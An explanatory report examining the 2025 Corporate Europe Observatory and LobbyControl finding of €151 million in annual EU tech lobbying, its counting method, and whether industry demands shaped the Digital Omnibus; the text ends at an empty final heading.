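# The 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report on €151 million of tech lobbying in the EU

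## How EU tech lobbying was counted before 2025

On 29 October 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a study of how much technology companies and their associations spend on lobbying EU institutions. They put the total at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). The total covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025), and the groups tied its growth to an industry campaign against EU digital law. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) described pressure from the Trump administration on the same rules in the same months. The study was the groups' third count in four years, and all three used the same public database and added up its entries in the same way.

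### The two groups

Corporate Europe Observatory is based in Brussels and has operated since 1997. It describes its purpose on its *Who we are* page as exposing and challenging the "privileged access and influence" of corporations in EU policy making. It refuses money from companies and EU institutions and relies on individual donations and foundation grants. Its funders for 2024 included the Adessium Foundation (€149,000), the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and Reset (€70,167), which itself campaigns for tighter rules on Big Tech.

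LobbyControl, founded in Cologne in 2005, depends more on its members. Of its roughly €2.06 million in income in 2024, €923,000 came from member fees, €739,000 from individual donors, €230,000 from foundations and other non-profits, and none from companies or public bodies, according to its *About Us*. Member fees rose to €1.10 million in 2025, according to its *Einnahmen-Ausgaben-Überschussrechnung* (2026), a statement of income and spending. Its largest known foundation donor, the Schöpflin Stiftung, gives €150,000 a year.

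Both groups want stricter rules for lobbyists and technology companies. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), the first of the three counts, ends with demands including a ban on surveillance-based advertising and new legal tools to break up digital monopolies. LobbyControl's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), lists pushing back Big Tech's lobbying power as one of the group's aims. A large total helps that cause, so it is worth checking how the groups calculate it. Anyone can do so, because the raw figures are public and come from the companies.

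The groups use data from LobbyFacts, a website they run together. It has copied the EU's lobbying database every day since February 2012 and keeps the old versions, so users can see what a company declared in earlier years. According to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*, the most important gap in the archive runs from September 2021 to May 2022, when the EU was changing the format of entries and its daily files lacked some financial data.

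### The Transparency Register

LobbyFacts takes its data from the Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. The European Parliament, the Council (where national governments sit) and the Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes its laws) run the register. Its current form dates from the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021 on a mandatory transparency register* (2021).

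No law requires lobbyists to register, despite the word "mandatory" in that title. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe registration as voluntary, but list it as a condition for meeting Commissioners and their private offices, getting a long-term pass to the Parliament, and speaking at a committee hearing. These conditions make registration close to obligatory for a company with serious business in Brussels.

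Lobbying here includes meetings and replies to public consultations, as well as campaigns, events, position papers and commissioned research if their purpose is to shape EU policy. Companies do not have to declare some large expenses, such as defending themselves in EU competition cases or getting legal advice on complying with existing law.

To complete its entry, a company names the laws it is trying to influence and the associations it belongs to, then counts its lobbyists in full-time equivalents. If a full week is 40 hours, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 full-time equivalents. The company then estimates how much it spent on lobbying in a year. The estimate covers salaries, a share of the rent, campaigns and advertising, travel, consultants' fees, and the part of its association fees that pays for lobbying. The public sees only the cost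 band into which the total falls.

The European Union agreement sets 33 bands. The lowest covers everything under €10,000. Between €100,000 and €1 million, each band is €100,000 wide; the width then grows to €250,000 (up to €3 million), €500,000 (up to €7 million) and €1 million (up to €10 million). The top band, "≥ 10 000 000", is open-ended, so the €10 million that Kroet and others reported for Meta in 2025 is a minimum. A company that spent €11 million and one that spent €30 million would have identical entries. The two groups acknowledge this in a later study, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which gives Meta's figure as "€10 million+".

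A total drawn from the register on a single day also mixes spending from different years. Each entry covers the most recent financial year for which the company has closed its accounts, and each company must renew its entry every twelve months, on its own date. In October 2025, a company whose accounts follow the calendar year and which renews each November would still show its 2023 costs, while a competitor that renews in spring would already show 2024. Most of the money in the 2025 count was therefore spent before 2025.

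All of this is self-reported. A secretariat screens new entries and can remove a registrant and bar it for up to two years, but it cannot impose fines. A complaint that the two groups made in 2025 about implausible entries from all sectors gives some idea of the error rate. According to LobbyControl, it led to €47.7 million of changes. About €45 million of this came from reductions and deleted entries, so in money terms the errors were overwhelmingly overstatements. Additions came to only €2.45 million, although the groups stress under-reporting and nine corporate lobbies had to raise their figures, Nestlé by €850,000. The inflated entries that the groups removed from their 2026 list came from little-known registrants without a Brussels office, so overstatement is probably a bigger problem for a total covering several hundred registrants than for the figures of Microsoft or Apple.

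The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, found a different weakness in that registrants choose their own category, which determines what they must disclose. Since September 2021, organisations that class themselves as non-commercial have had to disclose their total budget but not their lobbying costs. A think tank that takes money from technology companies can therefore stay out of any ranking by lobbying costs, even if it argues its funders' case.

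### From entries to a total

The groups first decide which companies belong to the digital industry. In 2021 Bank and colleagues searched the register for companies that had declared an interest in the "digital economy and society" and found 1,277. They kept firms that sell hardware, software, telecommunications or information services, and dropped most banks and consultancies, as well as publishers, broadcasters and postal companies. They then added missing companies from a Forbes list of the top 100 digital companies and from the member lists of trade associations such as DigitalEurope.

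Each organisation then gets a single sum, the lowest value of its cost band. In the band below €10,000 the lowest value would be zero, so the groups use €5,000 instead. Finally they add everything up. They used the same rule in 2023, and again in 2025, as the news article *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains. With three invented organisations the sum looks like this:

| Organisation | Declared band | Value counted |
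|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | €7,000,000–7,999,999 | €7,000,000 |
| Trade association | €400,000–499,999 | €400,000 |
| Start-up | under €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Total | | €7,405,000 |

The three could have spent between €7.4 million and about €8.5 million, so the method produces a figure almost at the bottom of the possible range. The groups call their totals conservative, which is accurate for their treatment of the bands.

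Membership fees have the opposite effect. If the cloud company pays the trade association €50,000 a year for lobbying, the company includes the fee in its costs and the association includes the same money in its own when it spends it, so adding the two figures counts it twice. The EU Transparency Register guidelines expressly permit this "double counting", and since the groups' lists contain both companies and their associations, the totals must include some of it. The double-counted amount cannot be much larger than what the associations themselves declare, so it is unlikely to cancel the effect of the bands, but it means that €151 million is not a strict minimum.

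The bands also make a single company's recorded budget move in jumps. If the cloud company's costs rose from €7.05 million to €7.95 million, the count would not change, but another €100,000 would then add €1 million to it. These jumps should roughly even out across hundreds of organisations, but may not for one firm over two years.

### The laws at stake

Four EU laws recur in the groups' studies. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people the right to see, correct and delete what a company holds on them. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion under the GDPR and ordered it to stop sending data to the US, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook owner Meta lobbied Taoiseach, Tánaiste and others on EU-US data transfers*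 (2023).

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content once they know of it and to explain their moderation decisions to users. The largest platforms must also undergo outside audits and assess the risks their services create for society, including through the algorithms that rank what people see.

The Digital Markets Act limits the economic power of "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses can hardly reach their customers without them. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above those of rivals, must get a user's consent before merging personal data from their different services, and must open some of their functions to competitors.

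The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates artificial intelligence according to risk. It bans a few practices, places almost no requirements on most systems, and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assists the police. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots, have separate obligations.

### The counts of 2021 and 2023

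The first count appeared in August 2021, while Parliament and Council were working on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Bank and colleagues found 612 organisations and 1,452 lobbyists, with spending of more than €97 million a year. Google spent the most, at €5.75 million, followed by Facebook (now Meta) with €5.5 million, Microsoft with €5.25 million, Apple with €3.5 million, Huawei with €3 million and Amazon with €2.75 million. The top ten accounted for about a third of the total, while three quarters of the companies had budgets below €200,000.

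The €97 million total does not cover all 612 organisations. According to the study's annex, 84 of them had no entry in the register and another 18 had declared no costs. The study also left 69 companies out of the sum because they work mainly in other sectors. Depending on how far these groups overlap, the total comes from between 441 and 510 organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* bases the claim that tech had become the biggest lobbying sector in Brussels on the ten largest spenders in each industry, not on whole sectors.

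The 2021 study offered a different kind of evidence about influence. Senior Commission officials had held more than 270 meetings on the two proposals, three quarters of them with industry lobbyists, and a leaked Google strategy paper set out how the company meant to resist the new rules. This is evidence of lobbyists' access and Google's intent, but it is harder to establish how far the meetings or Google's strategy changed the text of the two laws, which passed in 2022.

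The groups repeated the count two years after the first. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* put the new total at €113 million, a rise of 16.5 per cent, and listed 651 organisations. Meta had moved to the top with €8 million, and Apple had doubled its budget to €7 million. Together they accounted for €6 million of the €16 million increase. The top ten spent €40 million in total. The figures lagged behind publication. By the groups' own account, Apple's doubling, the headline example of 2023, took place between 2020 and 2022.

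The comparison with 2021 slightly understates growth for companies the size of Google and Microsoft. The first count listed Microsoft at €5.25 million and Google at €5.75 million. Neither figure is the lower limit of a band in today's register, so the first count must have used the narrower bands that applied before the register changed its format in September 2021. Under the current bands, the same Google spending would have counted as €5.5 million.

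By 2023 the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were law, and LobbyControl's Verena Leyendecker was calling for ambitious enforcement of both. The AI Act was not yet final, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory warned that the industry's lobbying threatened to "fatally water down" the text.

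## What the October 2025 report found

The total of €151 million was 33.6 per cent higher than in 2023 and 55.6 per cent higher than in 2021. According to a Computerworld article reprinted by Mincom, Cuba's communications ministry, the two groups wrote in their October 2025 study, *Big Tech lobby budgets hit record levels*, that the total had risen because the largest companies had raised their budgets again and many new organisations had started to lobby in Brussels.

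### The largest spenders

The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million, compared with €40 million for the top ten in 2023. Euronews (2025) lists them as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. All are companies except DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include many of the same firms. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* reports that Meta declared at least €10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon €7 million each. That leaves about €18 million for the other six.

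Amazon's budget grew the most, by €4.27 million, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). Microsoft and Meta each added about €2 million, and DigitalEurope added €1.25 million. These increases are approximate because spending is reported in bands. Microsoft's move from €5 million to €7 million, for example, could reflect a rise of between €1.5 million and €3 million. Amazon's spending more than doubled wherever in the bands the true figures fall.

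### What drove the rise

The industry total grew by €38 million, and those four organisations account for about €9.5 million of that, or a quarter. Their increase is slightly larger than the top ten's €9 million, which is possible because the top ten changed between the two years. Deutsche Telekom, for example, entered the top ten in 2023, according to LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow*, but had dropped out by 2025.

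The remaining €29 million of the increase came from organisations outside the top ten, whose spending rose by 40 per cent, from €73 million to €102 million. The top ten's spending rose by 22.5 per cent, so their share of the total fell from about 35 to 32 per cent. The groups are right to call the spending concentrated, since ten of the 733 organisations still pay for almost a third of the industry's lobbying, but it became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025.

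How much of the growth came from new organisations depends on a figure that the groups have given in two versions. The 2025 report compares its 733 organisations with 565 in 2023. On that basis the average budget barely moved, from €200,000 to €206,000, and almost the entire increase matches the growth in numbers. But in its 2023 release Corporate Europe Observatory counted 651 organisations, with the same total of €113 million. The larger number lowers the 2023 average and makes the later rise in budgets much steeper:

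| | 2023, counting 565 | 2023, counting 651 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | €113 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Organisations | 565 | 651 | 733 |
| Average budget | €200,000 | €174,000 | €206,000 |
| Growth in organisations to 2025 | 30% | 13% | |
| Growth in average budget to 2025 | 3% | 19% | |

Mincom and Marinescu both repeat the figure of 565 without explaining the change. The groups may have dropped organisations with no entry in the Transparency Register. The 2021 list by Bank and colleagues included 84 of these, and the two figures for 2023 differ by 86. If so, 565 is the better number to compare with 733 registered organisations. However, LobbyControl wrote in 2023 that it had already removed smaller companies that were no longer in the register, so it is less likely that this many unregistered organisations remained. Without an explanation from the groups,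 it is unclear whether the average budget grew by 3 per cent or 19 per cent, before adjusting for inflation.

Even if average spending per organisation had stayed flat, newcomers would not necessarily have accounted for most of the increase. In 2023, three quarters of the companies spent less than €200,000 each. If the 168 additional organisations spent €50,000 each, they would add €8.4 million, less than a quarter of the increase. They would need to spend an average of €173,000 to account for all €29 million of the growth outside the top ten, which is a lot for start-ups and first-time registrants. Medium-sized organisations that were already lobbying in 2023 probably raised their budgets too.

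### Why more organisations registered

The groups give three reasons for the new entries. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, have established themselves in Brussels. The drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI drew in many more firms. Since December 2024, companies have also had to register to meet mid-level Commission officials, a requirement that previously applied only to meetings with top officials.

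The December 2024 rule complicates comparison with 2023. A company that had met mid-level officials for years without registering would now appear as a newcomer, and its whole budget would count as growth. The groups acknowledge that the rule may have brought more companies into the register. Without knowing how many, readers cannot tell how much of the growth is new lobbying and how much was previously unregistered.

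Corrections to the register can also raise the declared total without any new spending. LobbyControl (2025) announced in October that the register's staff had made Allied for Startups, an association LobbyControl calls a Big Tech front group, correct a budget it had under-reported for years.

Other entries are too high. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), published in February, is a ranking that covers all industries. For it, the groups examined 175 registrants that declared €1 million or more and removed 12 because their figures seemed implausible. At least three of the 12, the FIWARE Foundation, ITTI and Kontomatik, work in software. Any such entry left in the October count would have added at least €1 million to the total.

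### Comparison with other industries

Five of the six companies that spend most on EU lobbying are technology companies, according to Agence Europe. The groups also compared the ten largest spenders in technology with the top ten in other industries, but accounts of the result differ. Marinescu writes that the tech companies spend twice as much as the large energy companies and three times more than their counterparts in pharmaceuticals, finance "or" cars, which suggests each industry was compared separately. The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* quotes the threefold figure for pharmaceuticals, finance "and" cars, which could also mean all three combined. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives no ratio and reports only that the ten tech companies "together outspend" the others.

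The groups' February data help to settle the question. Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives totals by industry for registrants that declared at least €1 million. The last column below shows what the October ratios would imply if they applied to each industry separately:

| Industry | Registrants declaring €1 million or more, February 2025 | Ten largest spenders, October 2025 |
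|---|---|---|
| Technology | €67 million | €49 million (reported) |
| Banking and finance | €53.75 million | about €16 million (implied) |
| Energy | €45 million | about €25 million (implied) |
| Pharmaceuticals | €21.75 million | about €16 million (implied) |

The threefold ratio must compare tech's ten biggest spenders with the ten biggest in each of the other three industries separately, provided that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted trade associations in every industry, as they did with DigitalEurope in tech. If tech's ten had spent three times as much as the other thirty organisations combined, those thirty would have spent only about €16 million. But every registrant in the February data declared at least €1 million, so the ten largest in finance and the ten largest in pharmaceuticals must have spent at least €20 million together, without counting any car makers.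 This holds even if either industry had fewer than ten registrants in the data, because each industry's total exceeds €10 million.

The ratios for energy and pharmaceuticals look plausible on their own, but the one for finance does not. If the ten largest spenders in finance spent only €16 million in total, they would average €1.6 million, and no smaller spender could exceed that average. Finance would then need at least 33 registrants above €1 million to reach €53.75 million. The 162 registrants in the full February list average €2.1 million. At that average, finance would have about 25 registrants, and its top ten would spend at least €21 million.

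The claim about finance probably holds only if the groups left out financial trade associations, which matter a great deal in that industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's two examples of large spenders in finance, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe and the European Banking Federation, are both associations, while its tech examples, Meta and Microsoft, are companies. Technology clearly leads in a ranking of individual companies. Among all large registrants, its lead over finance was about 25 per cent in February 2025 and only about €6 million by June 2026, according to figures in Pisonero Hernández, *Tech giants top lobbying spending*.

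### Lobbyists and meetings

The digital industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. The groups point out that this is more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The average is only 1.2 lobbyists per organisation because most of the 733 organisations are small. Spending per lobbyist rose by about 5 per cent, from €162,000 to €170,000.

The industry's lobbyists held 437 passes to the Parliament's buildings. DigitalEurope had 27, Google 16, Microsoft 11 and GSMA Europe, which represents mobile operators, 10. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, but some work part-time, so the share of individuals with a pass is probably somewhat below 437 out of 890, or 49 per cent.

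The report's figures on meetings cover only the five Big Tech firms, between January and June 2025. In those six months they had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials and 232 with members of Parliament, or 1.17 and 1.87 per working day. The separate counts for each company add up to more:

| Company | Senior Commission officials | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 |
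| Microsoft | 36 | 34 |
| Google | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 |
| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 |
| Total in the report | 146 | 232 |

Joint meetings are the most likely explanation. If Amazon and Google attend the same meeting, it counts once in the total but twice across the separate company counts. The surplus of 24 at the Commission could come from 24 meetings with two of the firms each, or from as few as six with all five. In Parliament, between two and eight joint meetings would explain the surplus.

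The meeting counts do not closely match the lobbying budgets. Meta spent the most and had the most meetings with members of Parliament, but it had the fewest with senior Commission officials. Google spent less than Meta, Microsoft, Apple or Amazon but met Commission officials almost as often as Microsoft. Because the counts cover only five companies, they cannot show whether those companies had better access than anyone else. The 2021 study was more informative on this point because it compared industry's share of meetings with everyone else's.

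AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, or 40 per cent. Data centres and cloud services came up in 23, the Digital Services Act in 17, and the Digital Markets Act in 16. Another 16 concerned the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law against addictive design and manipulative website layouts.

In Parliament, the three members who met the companies most often all belonged to the centre-right European People's Party: Jörgen Warborn (seven meetings), Aura Salla (six) and Pablo Arias Echeverría (five). The groups single out Salla, who used to lobby for Meta. They also criticise members for continuing to meet Amazon, which lost its passes to Parliament in February 2024 after refusing to attend a hearing on working conditions in its warehouses. Amazon still had 49 meetings with members in the first half of 2025.

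### Lobbying on the code of practice

One reason for the number of meetings on AI was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was being drafted at the time. This voluntary code sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. The two groups had investigated the drafting in spring 2025, using interviews with participants and confidential lobby papers, and published the results in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

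More than 1,000 parties expressed interest in taking part in the drafting, and the Commission's AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. These included rights groups and academics as well as businesses, so the October report may slightly overstate corporate involvement when it refers to hundreds of companies. Developers of AI models had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The reported list of invitees to these workshops included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, among them all five Big Tech firms, OpenAI and Anthropic.

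The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops. They could attend working group meetings and plenaries, but they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

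Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true of the number of participants. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The groups compared the companies' requests with changes to the text. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the systemic risks, which developers must assess and reduce, to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. The companies also objected to checks on the copyright status of datasets obtained from others. The third draft replaced the earlier drafts' "copyright due diligence" with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

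This is better evidence of influence than a budget figure because it connects particular requests with particular edits, but other explanations are possible. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation of AI, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The developers also had leverage that did not depend on lobbying budgets, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main companies refuse to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes.

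### Consultancies and think tanks

The five Big Tech firms together spend more than €9 million a year on lobbying consultancies. Amazon pays €2.84 million, Apple €2.3 million and Meta €1.5 million, which leaves roughly €2.4 million between Google and Microsoft. Transparency International EU earlier estimated that the five firms paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year, so this spending has probably grown. The €151 million total should include these fees.

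All five firms also fund the think tanks Bruegel, the Centre for European Reform, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and the Centre on Regulation in Europe. In 2021, Google and Meta stood out for the number of think tanks they sponsored, but by 2025 the others were doing the same. The groups argue that the companies use this funding to spread their positions, but note that the amounts are not public.

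Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate members of CEPS pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, which lets them join task forces on EU policy and help choose research priorities. At those rates, the five firms would together pay CEPS between €75,000 and €150,000 a year, which is small compared with their lobbying budgets.

The AI Office also hired CEPS, along with the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, to support the drafting of the code of practice. People involved in the process said the contractors prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had business ties with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Intellera's owner, Accenture, worked with all three. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically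 problematic.

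## Whether lobbying shaped the Digital Omnibus

Three weeks after the two groups published their report in October, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on AI, data and privacy. The groups had warned of something like it, arguing that the industry was spending more than ever just as the Trump administration attacked EU technology rules and the Commission looked for regulation to cut. In a passage that Kroet quotes, they accused tech associations of using "their lavish budgets to aggressively push for the deregulation" of EU digital law.

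The argument rests on political conditions as well as money. Lobbyists who want a weaker law usually have to persuade officials who would rather keep it. In 2025, however, the Commission had already promised simpler rules, and the US government was threatening tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. Even a small lobbying effort might have had a large effect under those conditions, and the five Big Tech firms had more than one meeting per working day with senior Commission officials.

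### What companies asked for before November

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked EU leaders on 26 June 2025 to postpone the AI Act "until all missing elements are in place" (*AI Act*, 2025). It was mainly concerned with the obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which were due to start on 2 August although important guidance was still missing.

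In its reply to a Commission consultation in September, Apple (2025) wrote that a different law, the Digital Markets Act, "should be repealed" while the EU prepared a more suitable one. If the act stayed in force, Apple wanted an independent European agency to take over enforcement from the Commission.

The Commission publicly refused both requests. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "absolutely no intention" of repealing the Digital Markets Act, according to Naharnet's *Apple asks EU to scrap landmark digital competition law*. On the AI Act, IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes him as saying in July that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". When the October report came out, the Commission still said it was not considering a stop-the-clock, although Kroet noted that the Commission's coming package might ease the burden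 on companies.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had been less firm. In early June, before CCIA Europe's call, she said the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the AI Act if technical standards were late, Stieffatre reported in *AI Act*.

The first replies to the October report barely addressed its findings. DigitalEurope's head, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that the association had grown because industries such as manufacturing, defence and healthcare were becoming digital, and that European chief executives were worried about complex and fragmented rules. Amazon said that it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers. Neither disputed the €151 million figure. Meta, Microsoft, Apple and the Commission had not replied when the article appeared. Earlier in the year, before the report, some members of Parliament had complained that Virkkunen was too quiet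 about Trump's tariff threats.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as two proposals, one for the AI Act and one for data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the AI proposal.

Its most prominent change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, the rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and 12 months for AI built into regulated products. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

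Other amendments would end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and give providers of generative AI systems already on the market six more months to start marking their output as AI-generated. The Commission also wanted to remove a registration duty and to let more developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias.

The data part would narrow the definition of personal data, so the GDPR would not cover information held by a company that could not reasonably identify the person behind it. It would also confirm that companies may train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. Websites could measure their own audiences without asking visitors to accept cookies.

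The European Commission gave its official reasons for the package in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). It said the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, that the AI Act needed "clear guidance and support" to work well, and that the GDPR changes would simplify rules "without lowering data protection standards". According to CIO Dive, Virkkunen said that the EU had "all the ingredients" to succeed and drew attention to start-ups and small businesses. An official quoted in Reuters' *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025) said that "simplification is not deregulation".

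The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the AI proposal, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt points out that under EU rules, initiatives in the Commission's work programme are generally expected to have one. An assessment would have had to compare the alternatives, so without one it is harder to tell why officials chose a particular wording or who suggested it.

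### Matching the demands with the text

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) examines whether lobbying shaped the Digital Omnibus. For each change, it quotes the Commission's text beside what companies and associations had requested. Many of the requests came from the Commission's public call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025, and others came from papers sent to national governments. The groups published the comparison on 14 January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’*.

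Four of the comparisons show how much the quality of the matches varies:

| Subject | Industry demand | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dot Europe: no registration for systems whose provider can justify that they pose no significant risk | Deletes the duty to register these systems |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Google: permit it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Permits it for all AI systems and models, with safeguards |
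| Start of high-risk rules | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after publication of the standards | Six or 12 months after confirmation that standards or other tools are available, with final dates |
| Requests to see one's own data | Google: permit refusal if a reply would take "disproportionate effort" | Permits refusal if a person "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection |

The proposal matches lobbying demands most closely on registration. A company whose software falls under a sensitive use can decide that it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the company then had to enter the software in a public database, where outsiders could question the decision. The proposal removed this requirement, which is exactly what Dot Europe, an association with Big Tech members, had asked for. DigitalEurope wanted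 to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether, but the Commission did not propose that.

The passage on bias that the groups quote from the proposal covers only high-risk systems, but Niestadt confirms that the proposal extended the permission to other AI systems and models. The groups' choice of quotation therefore makes their case look weaker than it is. The Information Technology Industry Council, another association, had requested nearly the same extension as Google.

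The proposal matched the industry's requests less closely on timing. The Commission offered six months after confirmation for sensitive uses, half of what DigitalEurope wanted. Meta had asked for a pause in implementing and enforcing the whole AI Act, and CCIA Europe's June statement had concentrated on general-purpose models. The obligations for those models had started in August 2025 as planned, and the proposal did not suspend them.

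The fourth comparison is weak. Google's test depends on how much effort a request takes the company, while the Commission's depends on the person's motive. Suppose a driver dismissed by a ride-hailing app asks for a single page of records to use in a lawsuit. The company could not call that a disproportionate effort, but it might call it an abuse. If someone instead requested ten years of complicated records out of concern for their privacy, the company might call the effort disproportionate but could not call the request an abuse. The groups report that the German government lobbied for the Commission's change and that Google had sent the government its own suggestion in August 2025. But the difference in wording makes it doubtful that Google's text was the source.

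The Digital Omnibus would also make it easier to use fully automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant them a loan. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that insurers' lobbying seems to have been "decisive" here, although Big Tech would benefit too.

The method's main weakness is that it starts from changes the Commission proposed and then looks for companies that wanted them, so it leaves out demands that failed, such as Apple's call to repeal the Digital Markets Act. When many organisations submit long lists of requests, some will resemble the final text whether or not anyone acted on them. A fairer test would take every request from companies, NGOs and small businesses and count how many from each group succeeded.

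According to Niestadt's summary of the call for evidence, business representatives wanted a new timetable for high-risk systems, while NGOs and citizens opposed one. Small businesses, which the Commission often cited as beneficiaries, asked for guidance and support tools "rather than legal changes". The Commission sided with business on the timetable and gave small companies legal changes that they had not put first. This gives some support to the groups' view that the package suited larger companies better, though it does not show why the Commission made these choices.

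The January analysis also covers lobbying in Parliament, which had yet to vote on the package. Meta had held 38 meetings with members of three groups to the right of the European People's Party since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that the company seemed to expect these members to provide a majority for the omnibus. The lobbying could affect the proposal's outcome, but meetings held after November cannot have influenced the Commission's draft.

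### Who answered the January analysis

A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the Commission "firmly rejects" the allegations and that civil society, small businesses and academics had "equal opportunity to provide input". An equal opportunity to comment does not guarantee that comments carry equal weight, and the spokesperson did not discuss any of the matching passages. CCIA Europe denied that its meetings with far-right members had increased, and said it supported the kind of simplification that former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta had recommended in reports for the EU. Meta did not respond.

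The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to answer allegations against them, then approached the eight companies and associations involved. Only two replied. The Centre's *EU* lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as not responding. Dot Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council also did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment, according to the Centre's *CCIA did not respond*.

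DigitalEurope (2026) objected to being portrayed as a voice of Big Tech. It has 120 corporate members from many industries, each with one vote and the same membership fee, and it said that its work on the omnibus mainly concerned the problems of sectors such as machinery and health technology. It wrote that its data protection proposals "do not remove core safeguards". In its reply, the association did not deny asking for the changes that the groups quote, but it gave a different account of who wanted them.

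Insurance Europe (2026) likewise defended its request but did not say how much influence it had. The association argued that people would keep the right to have a human review an automated decision, and that a 2023 court ruling the groups cited had never banned insurers or banks from using credit scores.

Another set of replies concerns *Addicted to the algorithm*, a Corporate Europe Observatory study published in February 2026 on lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, the planned law on addictive design. Of the 16 companies and associations the centre contacted, nine responded: Apple, Snap, TikTok, DigitalEurope, Allied for Startups, Chamber of Progress, the European Tech Alliance, FEDMA and IAB Europe. DigitalEurope answered both studies in one letter. The centre reports that all nine rejected the claims. Allied for Startups (2026) "respectfully" rejected the charge that it had tried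 to block new protections, and Chamber of Progress (2026) argued that existing laws already covered the problem. Apple's answer, in Business and Human Rights Centre's *Apple responded*, mostly referred readers to its earlier submission and expressed support for many of the law's aims. Google, Meta, Spotify and four associations gave no substantive reply.

None of these letters addresses the October report or its figures, so they cannot be read as disputing or accepting the €151 million figure.

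### Other reasons for the omnibus

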